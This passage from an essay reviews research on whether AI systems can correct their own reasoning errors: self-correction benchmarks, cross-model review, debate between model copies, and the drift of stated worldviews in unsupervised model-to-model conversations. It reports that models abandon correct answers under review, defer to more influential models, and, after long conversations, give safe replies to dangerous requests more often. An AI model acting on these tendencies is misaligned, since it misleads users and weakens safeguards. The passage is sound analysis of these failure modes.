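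Differences in starting opinion may not last either. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave each agent in a group the answer that one member of a human group had held before discussion. The share of groups reaching full agreement was 34 to 44 percentage points higher among the agents than among the people, depending on the version. When Shao changed the task so that the models could not rely on a memorised answer, the groups using a reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

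Changing a model's training alters it more deeply than changing its prompt. *The One-Word Census* (2026) had 105 models choose among equally good answers to trivial requests. In one category, 95% of the answers were "oak". Models with little training beyond their initial exposure to text, and models tuned to play a character, differed most from the rest. The major companies' heavily trained assistants were the most alike. This suggests that the later stages of training remove some variety that developers could choose to keep. However, a preference for oaks is very different from a standard for judging arguments, and an unusual answer is not necessarily useful.

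Using models from several companies helps somewhat. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy and got an error 6.6% smaller than when each team consisted of copies of one of those models. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that replacing copies with three different models raised the diversity of ideas by 34% and 15% in groups where some members had authority over others, but slightly lowered it in groups of equals.

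Different companies still train their models on much of the same human writing. Spiro compared the models' errors with those of people who made forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and found that both tended to overestimate the chance of "yes" on the same topics. This is weak evidence because there were only five topics, but it fits the idea that the models learned their biases from people. If one model has picked up an excessive preference for simple theories from philosophers, a model from another company may well have it too.

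### Diversity and ability

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a diverse group can outperform a group of its most able members. In their simulations, agents looked for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle. Each agent could check only the points at certain distances ahead, such as 2, 5 and 11 places, and moved whenever it found a higher one. When it could find no higher point, the next member of the group continued from there. A group of ten agents picked at random usually did better than a group of the ten that had done best alone.

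The best agents tended to look similar distances ahead, so they got stuck in the same places. An agent that checks only the points 2, 5 and 11 places ahead will miss a higher point 3 places ahead, and so will every copy of it. A worse agent that checks 3 places ahead can find that point and move the group to it.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked in 2014 as a misuse of mathematics. The theorem assumes that whenever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, another agent in the population can improve on it. It also draws the able group from a population so large that the group consists of copies of the single best agent. Thompson argued that the conclusion follows trivially from these assumptions and that we learn little from it about real groups. She also thought that the random groups in the simulations did well because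 they were chosen at random, not because they were diverse. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation in 2019.

Thompson's complaint is a good objection to applying the theorem to human committees, since the ten best surgeons in a country are not copies of each other. But an AI that consults its copies is in exactly the situation she found unrealistic, and even a million copies of the best reasoner in the world will all get stuck where it does.

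A diverse group may still do no better in practice. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried all 4,928 mixtures of two to five of their models, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate one. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rank job applicants. The employers hired the best applicants when they used each company's newest model, although these models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection. So if one AI were clearly a better philosopher than any other, giving weaker models equal votes might reduce accuracy. It could still use them as critics.

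A more serious limit for philosophy is that Hong and Page's agents all measure height correctly. They look in different places, but they immediately agree when one of them finds a higher point. An error of method is more like a faulty altimeter. If every agent's altimeter overstates the height of the northern half of the circle, a more varied search will only help the group find the northern point with the highest reading.

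### Which differences would expose an error of method

In Dai's terms, Hong and Page's agents propose different solutions but evaluate them in the same way. Giving copies different personas mostly seems to add the same kind of variety. A copy told to argue as a Kantian may bring up a promise that the original overlooked, but correcting the weight the original gives to promises requires copies that weigh them differently.

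The AI that deducted 1.1 points per principle would have kept friendship on its list of goods with any penalty below 1. If a developer gives five copies penalties of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, three will vote for the pleasure theory and two against it. The majority is still wrong, because the penalties are centered on the AI's original mistake of 1.1. But the split shows that the answer depends on the penalty, which identical copies would not have shown, however many there were.

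Disagreement among the copies is more useful here as a warning than as a vote. However, an AI can vary only the habits it knows it has. A complexity penalty written down as a number would be easy to vary, but a real model's preference for simplicity is spread across its parameters, and its developers may not know that it is excessive.

Standards that formed separately don't have this problem, because they can differ in ways nobody planned. A developer might train one model to argue mainly from mathematics and another mainly from the law, where judges reason from earlier cases and often distrust sweeping principles. The second model would probably give more weight to the judgement about the man whose friends secretly despise him. Neither model has to be the better philosopher. They would still need to share some standards, as Longino argued for human critics.

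Developers could check in advance whether two such models really differ by giving both a set of arguments with known flaws, such as subtle fallacies, and seeing whether they accept the same bad ones. This would measure r for judging arguments rather than recalling facts, but only for flaws that people already know how to recognise.

Shao's results suggest collecting each model's verdict before the models talk to each other, since discussion may remove their differences without correcting any errors. The original AI also should not be the final judge of which objections have merit. It could commit in advance to treat disagreement as a reason to wait or ask people, even when it finds the dissenters' arguments unconvincing.

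## What experiments show when models review their own reasoning

An AI that reflects alone has to judge every objection itself, including the ones it raises. Researchers have measured how well language models do this on questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Philosophical questions don't have agreed answers to check against, so these results apply to them only indirectly. The results are most useful where they show why self-review works or fails.

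### Rechecking an answer

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on experimenters using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. This prevented the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, the score fell to 91.5% after one round of self-review and 89.0% after two.

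GPT-4 attempted only 200 of the problems, so its total drop amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further on a larger set of common-sense questions, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer seems to have pushed it towards one of them.

Results for newer models are mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models, including some trained to reason at length, revise their answers. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

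The result depends on how often a model is right to begin with. Let A be its accuracy before revision, R the share of its wrong answers that revision fixes, and H the share of its right answers that revision spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − A)·R − A·H

Llama-3.1-8B first got 17.4% of the GSM8K problems right. When it revised its answers, it fixed 35.0% of the wrong ones and spoiled 19.1% of the right ones, which raised its accuracy by about 26 points. A model with the same two rates that started at 80% would lose about 8 points. Revision raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy is below R ÷ (R + H), where R is the share of wrong answers fixed and H is the share of right answers spoiled. At these rates, that threshold is about 65%.

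An AI revising its view of ethics would not know A, R or H, so it could not tell whether another round was more likely to improve or damage that view. Zhang also trained classifiers to predict from a model's first answer whether revision would help. One raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions about passages from 80.8% to 86.0%, whereas revising every answer had lowered it to 72.3%. But training the classifiers required the correct answers, which nobody could supply in philosophy.

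The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same answers about passages. All five lowered average accuracy, a neutral instruction lowered it least, and forceful instructions to switch caused more new mistakes than corrections. An AI could have the same problem if it told a copy of itself to attack its conclusions as hard as an opponent would, and then gave in too easily.

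Models do much better when they can check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic problems that involve finding true-or-false values to satisfy a long formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

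On expert-level multiple-choice questions, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its score rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

Stav and colleagues also compared tasks within one reasoning benchmark. Self-correction helped more on tasks that two other models rated as easier to check (correlation 0.65) and on those they rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). It helped little or not at all on tasks rated low on both, such as recommending films. Philosophical questions usually need a lot of reasoning but offer few ways to check the answer, so it is hard to predict from these results how much self-correction would help with them. It would probably help most with finding contradictions like the one in Frege's axioms.

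Reconsidering can also make answers worse on questions with no single right answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. The other four models did not get worse. If a model changes its position almost every time someone asks it to think again, the change is little evidence against the original position.

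### Errors in a model's own text

A model may fail to fix an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't look. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, a model that reads "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's message may politely correct it, but leave the same statement alone when it appears in its own reply. Tsui measures this "blind spot" as:

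blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for its own errors than for a user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of a user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open-source models without extended reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

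This resembles the experiment in which people rejected their own arguments when they believed someone else had written them. Tsui attributes the models' blind spot to the examples they learn from, not to pride. The typical example in ordinary training sets contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of course, while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76.0%. Current reasoning models may therefore have much less of this problem.

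Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, even about older models. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, they inserted mistakes into the step-by-step reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models, including those with no special training for long reasoning, robustly corrected the mistakes.

Besides these inserted errors, Tsui collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so attributing the errors to a user did not help with roughly nine in ten. Errors of method are probably more like these than like the inserted errors, because a model makes them by following the same standards it would use to check its work. An AI that reviewed its philosophical arguments without knowing they were its own might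 therefore catch some careless mistakes but miss most errors of method.

### Changing the reviewer

A model that overlooks errors in its own replies might find more of them in a new session, where the text is given to it as input. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a preprint by Song Tae-Eun, proposed this and reported that it worked. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) revisited the data and added models from other companies as reviewers.

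The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and each containing five planted errors. The reviewer was Claude in the same conversation, Claude in a new one, or one of three models from Google and OpenAI. Song scored 900 reviews by F1, which is high only if a reviewer finds many of the errors and raises few false alarms.

Claude scored 27.1% when reviewing in the same conversation and 28.6% in a new one, after Song excluded one run of doubtful origin. The difference could easily be chance, so starting a new conversation did not clearly help. A second review in the same conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new one. GPT-5.4, given the same instructions as Claude in a new conversation, scored 32.1%, which was not significantly different from Claude's 28.6%.

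The two models often found different errors, however. In one set of reviews, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (56.7%), whereas two separate reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). These were among the better runs, but even the weakest pairing of the two models (44.7%) found more than the best pair of reviews by Claude.

The overlap was 35 of the 85 errors that either model found, or 41%. Across all the runs, Song found that pairs of Claude reviews overlapped by 52% on average, and pairs with one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 overlapped by 46%. The reviewers were still far from independent. There were 65 errors that neither model found, compared with about 54 if their misses had been unrelated.

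The second model may have helped because it was better at reviewing, not because it was different. On the 29 texts with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and one review by each model found 82, a difference that was not significant. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, but nobody checked its decisions by hand. Claude's original outputs also no longer exist. The result is plausible but needs independent replication.

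The advantage also depended on the type of text. GPT-5.4 scored 40.7% on the tutorials and Claude 24.5%, but on code Claude led by 40.7% to 29.8%. Philosophical essays are more like tutorials than code, so an outside reviewer might have an advantage on them. But Song's planted errors were things like false facts and internal contradictions, which most reviewers would accept as errors once someone pointed them out. In philosophy, a reviewer with different standards may object to something the author still thinks is right.

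Outside reviewers also make their own mistakes. By Song's rough count, about 9% of the false alarms from the other companies' models came from gaps in their knowledge. Most often, the reviewer claimed that an unfamiliar feature or tool did not exist. A philosopher from another school can likewise mistake an unfamiliar idea for a confused one.

### Debate between copies

Copies of a model can also read each other's answers and argue. Huang and colleagues tried this with three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. The copies produced nine responses per problem and got 83.0% of the problems right, compared with 88.2% when nine copies voted without arguing.

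In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made the same comparison on seven benchmarks with five copies of a model. In the debates, each copy saw other copies' answers and could change its own, and the group voted at the end.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Llama3.1-8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

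Debate sometimes made models much less accurate. On simple arithmetic, five copies of Qwen were right 99% of the time when they voted without discussion, but only 67% of the time after five rounds of open debate.

Choi and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why debate adds so little. For example, five copies might each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, which gives each copy a 60% chance of answering correctly. Each copy then receives all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

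On average, three of the five answers are right, so the weights become 9 and 6, and the probability of a right answer is 9 ÷ 15, which is still 60%. If all five are right, the probability rises to 11 ÷ 15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7 ÷ 15, or 47%. These gains and losses cancel out on average, however many rounds the copies debate. Mathematicians call this a martingale. Debate makes the copies more alike without making them more likely to be right than when they started.

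The copies in this model count answers and ignore reasons. Debate would raise their accuracy if true conclusions tended to come with better arguments and the copies could recognise which arguments were better. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly level from round to round, so any such effect was weak. But the experiments used small models and short questions, and stronger models might learn more from each other's reasoning.

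Choi and colleagues improved debate by using the answer key to stop copies from abandoning a right answer. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. Encouraging copies to keep or adopt the majority's answer raised it to between 75% and 76%. This method needs no answer key, but it relies on the majority usually being right. If the copies share an error of method, it would make them more likely to keep that error.

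Giving copies of one model different roles, such as mathematician and lawyer, didn't change the results much. Voting still scored clearly higher on GSM8K, with 93.7% against 89.0% for the best debate, while debate scored slightly higher on medical questions, with 84.2% against 82.4%.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of different models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against, but did not measure accuracy. The two models became more alike as they talked, though some models changed more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own style, including its tendency to comment on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. If the same happened when one model reviewed another's philosophy, the more influential model might win whether or not it had the better argument.

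### Conversations without a task

In May 2025, Anthropic described what happened when two instances of Claude Opus 4 talked without a set topic. The description appeared in the model's system card, the document in which a company reports its tests of a model. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), the instances were given only a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact with another instance of the model.

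According to Ko and Geiping's summary of the findings, over 90% of these conversations followed the same course. The instances explored philosophical ideas, then thanked each other, and finally exchanged symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points.

One suggested explanation is that each instance responds to its partner's positive tendencies with slightly stronger ones, so they grow from message to message, as an error of method does when g is above 1. Nobody has confirmed this, and the behaviour remains poorly understood.

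Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in seven other models, using five 60-message conversations for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual phase within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The drift therefore also occurs in models from other companies, and at least one later Claude model mostly avoids it.

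The researchers then gave six of the models a questionnaire about their worldviews with one of the conversations still in context. Compared with their answers before the conversation, the models gave more support to moral relativism, relative truth, determinism and the idea that nature is conscious, and less to mechanistic explanations. Support for moral relativism rose whether or not the conversation had ended in spiritual bliss.

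This experiment comes closest of these to an AI reflecting on philosophy without supervision. The models changed their stated views on deep questions in a common direction, with nobody present to ask whether they had a good reason. But it is unclear whether any argument caused the change. Long conversations also made several models more likely to give safe replies to dangerous requests, and a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash. A long conversation may therefore change a model's later answers regardless of its topic.

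Ko and Geiping's debates suggest that a definite question might not completely prevent the drift. When a model debated a copy of itself, the text ended up in a region characteristic of that model, even after the researchers adjusted for the topic and even when neither copy had a side to defend. Their measure mixes style with content, so two debates could end in the same region and still reach different conclusions.

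### Disagreement within one train of thought

Reasoning models sometimes seem to argue with themselves before answering. They raise a doubt, try another approach and object to that too. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that these models do well because they simulate a group of people who disagree. The proposal draws on Mercier and Sperber's view of reasoning as argument.

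One study compared reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models. Another model then counted signs of conversation in the reasoning, such as a question followed by an answer or two conflicting points of view. The reasoning models showed far more of these signs, even after accounting for their longer reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 showed more on harder problems. This is only a correlation, since hard problems could produce both more doubt and more of whatever else helps solve them.

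In an experiment on a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that tends to accompany expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and artificially strengthened it. They tested the model on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening randomly chosen patterns helped much less.

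This is good evidence that the surprise pattern affects accuracy, but it doesn't show that disagreement does. Strengthening the pattern increased clashes between points of view, but also made the model check its results against the target far more often. Checking alone could explain much of the improvement, because on this puzzle it immediately reveals a wrong answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that only part of the effect passes through checking and similar strategies, but the rest may not come from disagreement. To test whether it does, researchers would have to suppress the disagreement, leave the checking intact, and see whether accuracy falls.

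They also trained small models on the puzzle. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, rewarded only for correct answers in the right format, produced more self-questioning as it improved. In a second test, they first trained some models on solutions written as dialogues and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of further training, the Qwen model trained on dialogues was right about 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the one trained on monologues. For a Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Dialogue helped these models learn, though again the dialogues may have trained them to check their work as well as to disagree.

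Inner disagreement could help an AI notice options it would otherwise miss. But the answers to these puzzles can be checked with arithmetic. In philosophy, the model would have to judge which voice is right by its own standards, as with the simulated Kantian.

### An experiment on philosophical method

None of these experiments tests whether a model can find a fault in its own philosophical method. Researchers could test this by training a model to overrate simplicity and then letting it reflect, as suggested earlier. They would learn more by also training a second version to underrate simplicity.

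Suppose the original model deducts 0.9 points from a theory for each principle, while one version of it deducts 1.1 and the other 0.7. Researchers can estimate these penalties by showing each version many pairs of theories and finding how many extra cases a theory must fit to make up for an extra principle. Each version then reflects on how to compare theories, writes down a revised method and uses it in the next round. After several rounds, the researchers estimate the penalties again with new theories. The researchers should not rely on asking the versions whether they have improved, because the models in Stroganov's experiment were often wrong about that.

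| Penalties after reflection | Gap (0.4 at the start) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.95 | 0.1 | Reflection reduces the planted errors |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.4 | Both versions drift the same way, and nothing is corrected |
| 0.5 and 1.3 | 0.8 | The planted errors grow |

Comparing the two versions removes any drift they share, such as the drift in the middle row. If both versions carry over the same fraction, g, of their error, each round multiplies the gap between them by g. The researchers could therefore estimate g without knowing the right penalty.

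The gap between the two versions might also close because the extra training wears off. To check, the researchers could have other copies of both versions hold equally long conversations about arithmetic. They could also train a version to avoid a known fallacy that the original model commits. If reflection undid this improvement as readily as it removed the planted errors, it would only be restoring the original model's habits.

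The researchers would then compare versions that reflect alone with versions that consult fresh copies, a model from another company, or human philosophers. Each version should get the same number of responses, so that outside critics don't seem better just because there was more discussion. If the gap closed as quickly without outsiders as with them, that would be evidence that an AI can correct this kind of error alone. If it closed only with outsiders, then an AI reflecting alone would lose social correction for at least one error of method.

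Even then, the experiment would test only for faults that people know how to plant. If the original model had some other fault, both versions would inherit it, and the gap between them could disappear while the fault remained.
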